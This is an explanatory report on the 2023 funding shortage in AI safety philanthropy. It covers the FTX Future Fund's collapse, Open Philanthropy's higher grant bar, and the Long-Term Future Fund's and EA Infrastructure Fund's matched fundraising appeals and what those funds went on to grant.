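# The 2023 funding shortage in AI safety: the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy

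## Why did money for AI safety projects become scarce, and how did Open Philanthropy raise its bar?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. In the early 2020s, most of the charitable money for it came from a few donors connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. People in the movement called much of this giving longtermist funding, meaning grants intended to improve the long-run future. In practice, these grants were mostly for AI safety, biosecurity and building the community that works on them. Funders and applicants argued about the grants publicly on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site.

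Open Philanthropy, which mainly advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving, was the largest funder. It recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, though most of its money has gone to global health, farm animals and other causes that are not longtermist. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. EA Funds ran two smaller funds. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects in AI safety, and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) made small grants to groups, research and services that support effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund also operated for most of 2022.

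The amounts below are rough, and they come from counts of public grant databases.

| Funder | Main source of money | Typical AI safety grant | Money to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz and Tuna | Organisations; median about $257,000 | About $46 million in 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | Organisations; median about $100,000 | About $30 million in 2023 |
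| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried | Anything from student stipends to $5 million | About $20 million by June 2022 |
| LTFF | Individual donors, Open Philanthropy, other funders | Individuals and new projects; median about $25,000 | About $4 million in 2023 |

These funders were less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and in 2023 it switched from direct grants to matching other donors' gifts to the LTFF and the EAIF.

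### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), published on 28 February, promised at least $100 million in grants and investments that year, and up to $1 billion if enough good projects turned up. The fund said the money came primarily from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The FTX Future Fund spent quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by June 2022, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Many of the grants came through outsiders to whom the fund had given their own budgets. Of the 262, 119 were for less than $50,000 each and totalled only about $2 million. They included career-transition grants and more than 20 payments of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research. These small grants were a tiny share of the fund's spending,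 but the LTFF specialised in grants like them, so people who lost one had an obvious next place to apply.

FTX collapsed in early November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" but gave no total. Some grantees who had already received their money were also at risk, because a bankruptcy estate can demand the return of payments made in the months before the filing.

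Open Philanthropy then invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse whose work fell within AI risk, biosecurity or community building. People could apply if their promised grants had not been paid, or if they held FTX money and wanted to set it aside for the creditors. Staff would judge these applications by the same standard as any others, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and they warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction.

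### Why the bar went up

A funder's bar is the lowest quality of proposal it will fund. In November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced that the bar for longtermist grants would have to rise and that the organisation would pause most new commitments until it knew by how much. The exceptions were mainly urgent grants that looked certain to meet any new bar.

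Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but after the collapse, proposals that the Future Fund would have paid for competed for Open Philanthropy's money too. Its own capital had also shrunk, because Moskovitz was heavily exposed to the falling stock of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Alexander Berger (2024), by then Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that available assets had fallen by roughly half over 2022 and that about half of that loss had since been recovered.

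The third cause, unrelated to any crash, was that more people wanted to do this work every year. Berger estimated that the set of proposals good enough to fund had been growing by around 50% a year, and Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks had already grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. When good proposals increase faster than a funder's budget, the funder has to raise its bar.

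According to Berger, Open Philanthropy had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that FTX's Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Dropping that prediction cut its estimate of future funding for the field by more than half. So a good part of what the field lost was money it had expected but that FTX turned out not to have.

### From a ranked list to a bar

Open Philanthropy's pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) explained how the organisation had set its new bar.

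Open Philanthropy's staff first ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with a number of grants by the defunct FTX-associated funders. A grant ranked above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, using rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists. They split some big grants into parts and ranked each part separately, because the first million dollars to an organisation can do much more good than the next million.

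To set a budget, they then asked how much they could spend each year if the capital were to run out in 20 to 50 years, assuming conservatively that longtermist work would get 30–50% of everything Open Philanthropy had. As with an annuity, the yearly payment that exhausts the capital over *n* years at a real return *r* is a fraction *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) of the starting sum. At a 5% return, that is about 8% a year over 20 years and about 5.5% over 50, or $80 million and $55 million a year on capital of $1 billion. Karnofsky called the difference "not huge", although the first figure is about 45% larger than the second.

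Finally they divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could also get money under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend, and last year it spent exactly that on grants A to E. Another funder, which paid for P, Q and R, has just collapsed. The merged ranking looks like this:

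| Rank | Grant | Who paid last year | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Surviving funder | $3m | $3m |
| 2 | P | Collapsed funder | $2m | $5m |
| 3 | B | Surviving funder | $2m | $7m |
| 4 | Q | Collapsed funder | $1m | $8m |
| 5 | C | Surviving funder | $2m | $10m |
| 6 | D | Surviving funder | $2m | $12m |
| 7 | R | Collapsed funder | $2m | $14m |
| 8 | E | Surviving funder | $1m | $15m |

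The money runs out at C, so C marks the new bar. D and E are as good as they were a year ago, but they no longer get funded. Of the $10 million that the funder spent last year, $7 million, or 70%, would still qualify. If the budget grows to $12 million, D is funded again, but E is still below the bar even though total spending is up by a fifth. This is how Karnofsky could announce a much higher bar and in the same post expect total longtermist funding to be "flat or up in the coming years".

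In the real exercise, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant money from those 18 months was in tier 4 or better, and about 70% was in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's point estimate was that 55% would still get funding, and he added that this did not make the other 45% bad grants. He expected to discontinue more grantees than usual, but to give them time to plan. Berger later wrote that a grant to help buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, would no longer qualify. He said Open Philanthropy had agreed to it when FTX money made resources look abundant, and that he had asked the owner to sell the venue.

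The 55% figure was a poor guide for applicants in 2023. It is a share of the dollars in grants already made, so it doesn't measure a new proposal's chance of success. It also depends heavily on a few very large grants. Haydn Belfield, a commenter on the post, counted 142 longtermist grants from the period, worth about $235 million, and found that the ten largest made up more than half of the total. The largest, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, made up about a sixth. Another commenter, Rubi Hudson, asked whether the higher bar affected individuals and organisations equally, and got no answer in the thread.

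### Why a budget, and why such a patient one

Karnofsky agreed that, in theory, it would be better for a funder to estimate how much good each grant does per dollar, perhaps as a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, and fund everything that beats the worst grant it ever expects to make. He had tried this and seen others try, but none of the attempts produced recommendations he trusted enough to override the informal method. Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant, the one the next dollar would pay for, was now two or three times as good as before. Karnofsky said he had no good answer, and that the difficulty of putting such numbers on longtermist grants was much of the reason for ranking them instead.

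Berger offered a rule of thumb a year later. If the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. Halving the expected spending would then double the good an extra dollar does. On that assumption the answer to Todd's question is "more than double", but that number comes from the assumed curve and a forecast of FTX's giving that Berger himself disowned, not from evaluating actual grants.

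The budget method has its own weakness, because the bar depends on how long the money is supposed to last. Karnofsky wrote that spending under the new policy could roughly double before it was on pace to exhaust the capital in about 20 years. At the 5% return he assumed, that puts spending under the policy at about 4% of capital a year, which is less than the capital would earn. So on his assumptions Open Philanthropy was saving, and its bar was high partly because it chose to save.

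Bogdan Ionut Cirstea pressed this point in the comments, asking why not spend the AI money over five or ten years when many people in the field now expected very powerful AI soon. Karnofsky gave two reasons for keeping some back. A funder may want spare capital in a late "crunch time", when it is much clearer what needs doing, and even a 10–25% chance that AI takes longer justifies some saving. He agreed that faster spending could make sense if the grants just below the bar were strong enough, but after looking down the ranked list, he did not think they were. His case depends most on that judgment, which outsiders could not check because the list was private.

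### The request to publish the tiers

The most popular comment under the post asked Open Philanthropy to publish the list. The commenter, weeatquince, who had ties to the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, pointed out that global health funders say openly which charities clear their bar. If the tiers were public, weeatquince argued, founders could design projects that Open Philanthropy would want, other donors could fill gaps, and critics could find mistakes.

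The commenter Aleks_K replied that readers would take one grant's grade as a grade for the whole organisation, and would not see the private information behind it. Jason, another commenter, doubted that the tiers were precise enough to publish. Staff had made them quickly to find one cut-off, so he suggested treating each as accurate to within one tier.

Jonas Vollmer proposed letting grantees opt in to having their tiers made public, and volunteered his own Atlas Fellowship. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone volunteered their organisations too. Belfield thought even this would be slow, because there were perhaps 100 to 120 grantees to contact and many would want to dispute their grade first. A few days later Vollmer withdrew the proposal, saying he did not trust the community to interpret the tiers correctly. Hardly anyone objected to the more modest idea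 of telling each grantee its own tier in private, which would have helped organisations judge whether their next renewal was safe. Karnofsky replied to three other commenters in March but did not address either idea.

### Did spending hold up?

Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on catastrophic risks, the new name for its longtermist portfolio, was roughly flat in 2023. Berger wrote in a review of the year that it "hasn't increased much yet" and that the expansion had so far been in staff. Funding for AI safety alone may have fallen. It totaled about $46 million in 2023, while Belfield lists three AI grants from 2022 that add up to $38 million. Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that cover several years, so its annual totals vary, but nothing here suggests that it replaced the Future Fund's spending.

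In 2024, Open Philanthropy was also slow to fund technical AI safety, meaning research on the AI systems themselves. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put that year's commitments at roughly $50 million and called the rate of spending "too slow". His reasons, which did not include a shortage of money, were the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants.

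Funding then rose quickly. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. (The 2023 figure is also $46 million, but this is a coincidence, since that figure covers AI safety more broadly.) Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* uses a wider category that includes security and fieldbuilding. By that measure, commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public figures from mid-2026, gives similar totals of about $400 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion for 2026.

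Karnofsky correctly predicted growth but greatly underestimated it, and it came too late for anyone whose grant ran out in 2023. The reasons for the growth also differ from those he gave in January 2023. Coefficient Giving now cites its expectation that transformative AI will arrive sooner and a possible wave of new donors, and it says staff time is its main constraint.

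## How large were the two funds' gaps, and did the appeals fill them?

The EAIF depended on Open Philanthropy even more than the LTFF did. According to EA Funds (2023), Open Philanthropy supplied 84% of the EAIF's funding in 2022 and 40% of the LTFF's. The LTFF's April 2023 payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the LTFF's figure at about 45%. Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs.

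The organisations shared people too. Asya Bergal became chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy that April. Max Daniel, who had chaired the EAIF since mid-2021, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel, who supervised them both there, also sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity. In that role she regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds as its only full-time employee.

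### The separation from Open Philanthropy

On 2 August 2023 EA Funds announced that it and Open Philanthropy would become more independent of each other. Daniel stepped down as chair that day, and Bergal planned to step down in October. Parikh would take advice from a different board member. Instead of making fixed grants, Open Philanthropy would match other donors' gifts for six months, giving $2 for every $1, up to $3.5 million per fund.

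Parikh hoped that small projects would rely less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Fund managers had also been deferring to it, and several had told Parikh that they should give its views more weight than Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. If EA Funds were separate, it could fund work that Open Philanthropy found less promising, and a mistake by one organisation would do less harm to the other.

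Parikh also listed the downsides. EA Funds would have to spend much more of its time raising money, and good fund chairs would be hard to find. Both funds would probably run short of money and have to reject promising applications, including some that met other funders' standards.

In a section of the announcement written on Open Philanthropy's behalf, Zabel explained that the match was meant to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting. It was not necessarily a strong endorsement, Zabel said, and without the match the money would probably go to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. To keep the funds from replacing one dominant donor with another, Open Philanthropy would not match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field.

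A 2:1 match was an odd way to reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy, because it paid two-thirds of the combined amount for every matched gift. If the LTFF had raised exactly what it eventually asked for, Open Philanthropy would have supplied about 56% of the total, a larger share than in 2022. The gain in independence came from making Open Philanthropy's payments depend on other donors' choices. The separation did not fully last, since Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) records another $602,000 for EA Funds' running costs.

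### The arithmetic of the two appeals

Parikh's August announcement described the LTFF as having "a funding gap of $1M/month", but this was a spending target, the amount Parikh was confident the fund could give to projects above its current bar. The shortfall was smaller because Parikh expected about $120,000 a month in donations, based on recent months, which the match would turn into $360,000. That left $640,000 a month unfunded, or $3.84 million over six months. The match would add two dollars to each further dollar donated, so donors had to give only a third of this, and Parikh asked for an additional $1.27 million.

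This calculation leaves out the cap on Open Philanthropy's match. The expected $720,000 plus the extra $1.27 million makes $1.99 million in donations, which would require a $3.98 million match, but Open Philanthropy had promised at most $3.5 million. The match would run out once donors had given $1.75 million, bringing the total to $5.25 million. Donors would have to supply the last $750,000 of the $6 million target unmatched. They therefore needed to give about $1.78 million more than expected, roughly $500,000 more than Parikh asked for.

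At the end of August, Parikh and Linchuan (Linch) Zhang, an LTFF fund manager, published a fuller appeal for EA Funds, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. They accounted for the cap and added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs, although EA Funds had not yet decided whether to start charging ordinary donors for them. The table compares the LTFF's six-month figures.

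| | First announcement | The same, with the cap applied | Late-August appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.00m | $6.00m | $6.20m |
| Donations expected anyway | $0.72m | $0.72m | $0.70m |
| Further donations needed | $1.27m | $1.78m | $2.00m |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $3.98m | $3.50m | $3.50m |
| Total | $5.97m | $6.00m | $6.20m |

The EAIF's calculation did not have this problem. Its target was $800,000 a month, and Parikh expected $67,000 a month in donations, or about $200,000 with the match. That left $3.6 million unfunded over six months. An extra $1.2 million from donors, once matched, would cover this without reaching the cap. Operating costs raised the late-August request to about $1.3 million. Including the donations they already expected, the two funds wanted about $4.4 million from the public.

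About a quarter of the LTFF's published gap depended on which of its own targets one used. Its target of $1 million a month matched its average spending in March, April and May 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. But in the same report they hoped to raise "at least $10M for the coming year", which is closer to $830,000 a month. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) also used a target of about $5 million for six months. Using $5 million instead of $6 million as the six-month target reduces the shortfall in the first announcement from $3.84 million to $2.84 million.

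The EAIF's target had a weaker basis. It was the part of the fund's past spending that EA Funds believed would meet Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. EA Funds based that belief on what the appeal called "fairly brief input from Open Phil" and had not checked whether Open Philanthropy agreed. For both funds, the forecast of donations was a simple extrapolation from past giving.

Some fund managers wanted less than the official target. Oliver Habryka, who also helped run the LTFF, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Only about $430,000 of that would have to come from donors. Many applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, and needed money quickly to continue their projects. Habryka was unsure how valuable funding beyond roughly $2 million would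 be. Lawrence Chan, a guest fund manager, wanted another $2–3 million after reading one batch of AI safety applications.

### What the donors gave

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and the EAIF about $500,000, counting only money in the bank and very credible promises. With the match, the totals were $3.3 million and $1.5 million. Zhang wrote that the funds were no longer "very funding constrained" for the next six months, but that both could still use more money well.

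Zhang estimated that the LTFF could now spend about $550,000 a month, which was $450,000 below its target, and that the EAIF could spend about $250,000, which was $550,000 below its target. The improvement since August was larger than the slight drop in these gaps suggests, because the August figures counted six months of donations that had not yet arrived and Zhang's September figures did not. The LTFF now had more than twice the $1.3 million that Habryka had called exceptionally valuable.

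At least one potential donor withheld a large gift. A LessWrong commenter, sapphire, said they would wire $300,000–400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety funding actually helps advance AI capabilities. With the match, the donation would have been worth around $1 million to the LTFF. Several fund managers replied, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) later summarized the replies in *May 2023 to March 2024*, admitting that they could not give strong assurances.

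The two funds' fundraising diverged after September. On 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) announced that donors had filled its match. The public dashboard showed only $3.34 million of $3.5 million, but gifts not yet entered were enough to cover the rest. The fund had raised at least $1.75 million from donors and $5.25 million in total, about 85% of the $6.2 million it wanted, with six weeks of the period left. Donors had given about two-thirds of the $2.7 million the fund had asked them for. The fund later lowered its bar again from a peak around September.

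The EAIF's match stood at $1.3 million of $3.5 million on the same day, so donors had given about $650,000, only $150,000 more than Zhang had counted in mid-September. The appeal brought in a burst of money, but giving then fell to around $50,000 a month, less than the $67,000 a month that Parikh had expected without an appeal.

On 2 January 2024 the EA Infrastructure Fund reported that about $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy's match had been used. Ten days later Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024), in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, warned that about $2 million would go unclaimed unless more people gave before 2 February. The final count, in EA Infrastructure Fund's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024), was about $1.2 million from donors since the end of August. Open Philanthropy had matched about $1 million of that, bringing the total to $3.2 million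 over roughly nine months, whereas the appeal had sought $5 million in six. Open Philanthropy kept the remaining $1.5 million or so that it had offered in matching funds.

The EAIF depended on Open Philanthropy for 84% of its funding, so it started with fewer outside donors. The LTFF had published examples of what extra money would buy, but Zhang acknowledged in September that the EAIF had nothing comparable. The EAIF also had no permanent chair, and EA Funds was rethinking its strategy during the fundraising drive. Any of these could have put donors off, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

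### What a matched dollar was worth

Under a 2:1 match, the fund receives $3 for every $1 a donor gives. The donation doesn't necessarily do three times as much good, because the other $2 would otherwise have paid for something else, probably another longtermist grant, as Zabel had said.

Let *v* be the value of a dollar in Open Philanthropy's alternative grants, measured against a dollar in LTFF grants. The donation adds $3 to the LTFF and takes $2 from those alternatives, so its net effect, in LTFF dollars, is

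3 − 2*v*.

In the comments under the appeal, Zhang calculated that a donated dollar has the effect of $1.20 if Open Philanthropy's money does 90% as much good as the LTFF's, and of $2.80 if it does only 10% as much. The "between 1x and 3x" in Zhang and Parikh's post on marginal grants comes from the same reasoning. They told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of a charity whose next dollar would do more than that many times as much good as the LTFF's, with the exact number depending on the donor's opinion of Open Philanthropy.

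The match was therefore worth most to donors who thought poorly of Open Philanthropy, which was paying for it. A donor who trusted Open Philanthropy as much as the LTFF got no bonus. The match was still an improvement on fixed grants. Under those, according to the appeal, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less, making the donation worth only *v*.

The range from 1 to 3 assumes that *v* is no higher than 1, and one commenter, MichaelStJules, gave reasons to doubt this. Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for longtermist grants and wanted to support the funds less in future. The match may have resembled the large "exit grant" it made when it spun off its criminal justice programme, a generous way to stop funding something that no longer met its standards. If Open Philanthropy's own grants were better than the LTFF's, a matched dollar did less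 good than an unmatched one, and at *v* = 1.5 it did no net good.

Parikh took the match as evidence for the opposite view, since Open Philanthropy had made large grants to EA Funds before and was now trying to encourage others to give. Zabel praised past projects the funds had supported but declined to endorse the funds themselves for the future, which is consistent with both views. But Open Philanthropy had offered up to $7 million, which would be strange if it thought the money would do far more good elsewhere.

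The formula also assumes that the matching money would otherwise go unclaimed. That was true of the EAIF, where every eligible dollar brought in two that Open Philanthropy would have kept. But the LTFF's donors filled its match six weeks before the deadline. A dollar given to the LTFF in September therefore probably used matching money that a later donor would have claimed, so it added only itself to the fund's total, whatever the value of *v*. Nobody could be sure of this in September. By December, Zhang was suggesting that donors give to the EAIF if they liked both funds about equally and preferred either to Open Philanthropy's marginal grants.

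Commenters disagreed about how much it mattered that a gift came early. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, when the match would have ended. (Most of the last figure reflects the loss of the match, since $100 with the match is already $300.) TylerMaule, a donor, found it hard to believe that getting money three months sooner was worth a 40% premium. Most of the grants in question were stipends lasting six months to a year, so he asked why the fund couldn't pay half now and the rest once the big donors gave, or borrow $300,000 against the money it expected by the end of the year. Zhang replied to the borrowing idea that if the appeal brought in neither gifts nor promises, the fund would have to stop believing that forecast too.

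TylerMaule then offered to give to the LTFF immediately if EA Funds would pass on 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang said the offer might be useful if the LTFF was still badly short of money on 20 September. A week before that date, the fund had $3.3 million, so the 40% premium, if it was ever justified, was justified only briefly.

### Why Open Philanthropy did not fund the grants itself

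When Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) took questions on the EA Forum in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an anonymous reader asked why Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had left these grants to a public appeal if they were some of the best Habryka had ever seen. Zabel had written that the funds supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy "didn't encounter ourselves". The reader replied that the LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, so it could hardly be unaware of the applications waiting for money.

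Habryka disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, and replied that some divergence was therefore to be expected. Habryka also estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, while Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350–450 with seven or eight. That is about a third as many grants per person, although the team's grants were much larger. The team was already slow to answer its existing grantees, and Habryka thought that if the LTFF's applicants had gone there, most would have waited for months or received a quick reply telling them to try the LTFF. The estimates are loose, since Habryka had first put the team at 50–100 grants and three or four staff, and revised both numbers after Zhang objected.

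Bergal, who had inside knowledge of both organisations, estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to one of Open Philanthropy's programmes, which meant that Open Philanthropy had not rejected most of them. Bergal guessed that the grants Habryka favoured were mostly in AI safety research, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application process at the time. Only one person there, Ajeya Cotra, worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Bergal warned against concluding that a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, and thought it might yet support some of the MATS participants. Bergal had not looked closely at the grants Habryka had in mind, and took no position on whether they were as good as Habryka believed.

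Parikh said the shared chair had helped less than one might think. Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every good application that the LTFF couldn't afford to fund. The two organisations were working on a way to share applications that would let Open Philanthropy look at some of them without having to assess them all.

These replies explain well enough why Open Philanthropy did not assess hundreds of small applications itself, but not why it didn't give the LTFF a large direct grant. In the same reply, Habryka described such a grant as the only way Open Philanthropy could realistically fill the need, and a grant of $1.3 million would have taken far less staff time than judging the applications one by one. The explanation must come from the separation. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether anyone else thought the funds were worth paying for, and a direct grant would not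 have shown that. As a result, good, urgent applications to the LTFF had to wait for donors to respond. Too few donors responded to the EAIF's appeal, so $1.5 million stayed with Open Philanthropy.

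## What did the two funds turn down, and was money the only limit?

At the LTFF, one fund manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. According to the fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants, the threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. By the time of the appeal, it was 2.9.

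Many applications scored close to the bar, so even these small increases could rule out a lot of them. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the rise in late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year, assuming that scores meant the same thing throughout. In the summer of 2023, the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still passed.

The average often reflected only one or two people's views. In the question session that Zhang hosted in September 2023, Habryka said that in the vast majority of cases one manager evaluated the grant and the chair then checked the result. Managers could disagree sharply. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The main evaluator strongly supported the grant, two others doubted that it met the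 bar, and it passed on a vote. The fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that enthusiasm is a more reliable sign of big successes than consensus is.

### What different budgets would have bought

To show donors what their money would do, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget range, and Zhang changed and combined them into fictional grants. Each row below lists grants that the fund would probably make with that budget but not with the budget in the row above.

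| Budget for six months | Bar | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a computer science PhD to look for new ways AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500); a year of research on the inner workings of language models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a blog series on why this century matters ($15,000); two weeks' work on antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
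| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to change research field, after an earlier grant produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Travel to a conference to present a paper that the managers didn't think was very useful ($2,000) |

With $1.2 million, for example, the fund would probably have paid for everything in the first two rows and about $200,000 worth of the third. The $100,000 budget was not very realistic, because many of the managers would probably have quit with so little money to grant.

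The August bar of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million rows, so the appeal was mainly about grants like the translation and the antitrust paper. Habryka believed the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen, and these examples look modest by comparison. He could still be right, because the examples are random picks from a range $4 million wide and he was talking about the top third of it. Donors couldn't check this because the post did not rank grants within a range.

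Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a top university who wants to spend 6–12 months on a research project. A mentor likes the idea, but the fund's managers don't find it compelling. The median application like this scored just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. The fund had therefore started rejecting such applicants in November 2022, well before it ran short of cash, and would still have rejected most of them even if its fundraising appeal had fully succeeded.

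Zhang and Parikh listed weaknesses in the method. Managers scored carefully only near the threshold, because they were deciding whether an application passed, not how much good it would do per dollar. The ranking is therefore least reliable at the top and bottom. The fictional grants also leave out most of what managers knew about the applicants, which counted heavily in real decisions. And the calculation assumes that more money would not attract better applications.

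Even at the old bar, money would not always have been the limit. Before November 2022, the LTFF had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications scored above 2.0.

### The near misses

In November 2023 the LTFF published ten more fictional grants, all based on recent applications that it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Together they would have cost about $467,000. One was $10,000 for an immigration lawyer, so a British think-tank fellow in Washington could take a US government job on AI policy. Another was $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models, by someone whose previous LTFF grant had gone fairly well.

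A commenter asked to see grants just above the bar too, and the fund replied that they looked much the same. Another suggested offering applicants 80% of what they asked for. The fund already did this fairly often, but a 20% cut could make the offer unattractive to applicants with other options. By spring 2024 the fund's bar had dropped enough that Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the grants on the November list as ones it would now narrowly accept.

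In October 2023, *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch, 2023) gave a separate list of grants the EAIF might make at different budgets. With $100,000 for six months, the fund might support a well-made podcast on effective altruism ($25,000) and send a biology PhD student to a think tank's course on monitoring biological threats ($6,000). With $1 million it could add a national coordinator for EA Colombia ($12,000), and with $5 million a new organisation raising money in Singapore for global health charities ($170,000). It would need a $10 million budget to fund a $500,000 research group.

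Zhang, who did not make grants for the EAIF, warned that its reasoning was harder to generalise from than the LTFF's and that its strategy was likely to change.

### What the funds approved and paid

Both funds published payout reports covering the periods before and after the appeals. The *June 2023* report (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) covers the EAIF's grants from January 2022, and the *March 2024* report (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the following nine and a half months. Managers recommend a grant some time before the fund pays it, so the table lists recommended and paid amounts separately. A desk rejection is an application turned down without a full evaluation.

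| Fund and period | Recommended | Paid | Accepted, with desk rejections counted | Accepted, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022–April 2023 | $13.0m ($810,000 a month) | $12.16m ($760,000 a month) | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| LTFF, May 2023–March 2024 | $6.29m ($570,000 a month) | $5.36m ($490,000 a month) | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| EAIF, 2022 | $11.27m ($940,000 a month) | Not given | 44% | 51% |
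| EAIF, January–early June 2023 | $2.08m ($400,000 a month) | Not given | 34% | 43% |
| EAIF, mid-June 2023–March 2024 | $1.70m ($180,000 a month) | $1.39m ($150,000 a month) | 18.4% | 28.3% |

(The 44% and 34% are calculated from the EAIF's counts of applications, leaving out those still under evaluation.)

The LTFF made about 13 grants a month instead of 20, but its average grant stayed at about $37,000–38,000. Its managers recommended $570,000 a month in grants, close to the $550,000 that Zhang had estimated in September the fund could afford. The match is partly luck, since the period began before the shortage, but it suggests that the LTFF was spending about as much as it could.

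The LTFF also rejected some applications for reasons other than a lack of money. It became somewhat stricter about mechanistic interpretability, research into how neural networks work internally, because other organisations were now funding it and hiring the researchers.

The EAIF's recommended funding fell much further, to less than a fifth of its 2022 monthly rate. The fund handled about 28 applications a month, down from about 50, and accepted 18% of them, down from 44%. Its average grant fell from about $43,000 to $35,000. Together, these three changes account for the whole decline. The lower acceptance rate contributed most, followed by the drop in applications.

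Yet the EAIF still had about $2.3 million left from its reserves and the $3.2 million it had raised, Zhang and colleagues report. That would last about a year at the rate its managers were recommending grants. In September Zhang had thought the fund could spend $250,000 a month, but it recommended only $180,000. Its fundraising target had been $800,000.

The fund ended the period with enough money to cover a year's spending, which a shortage of money can't explain. Some caution made sense in late 2023, when nobody knew how much donors would give.

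### Why the EAIF spent so little

One reason was uncertainty about what the EAIF was for. In a December 2023 plan, Parikh and Zhang (2023) described the fund's focus as scattershot. It had paid for local EA groups, rationality meetups, AI safety retreats and early-stage global health projects. Managers had to compare, for example, a career helping people alive today with one aimed at the far future, and donors had trouble judging whether the fund was doing well.

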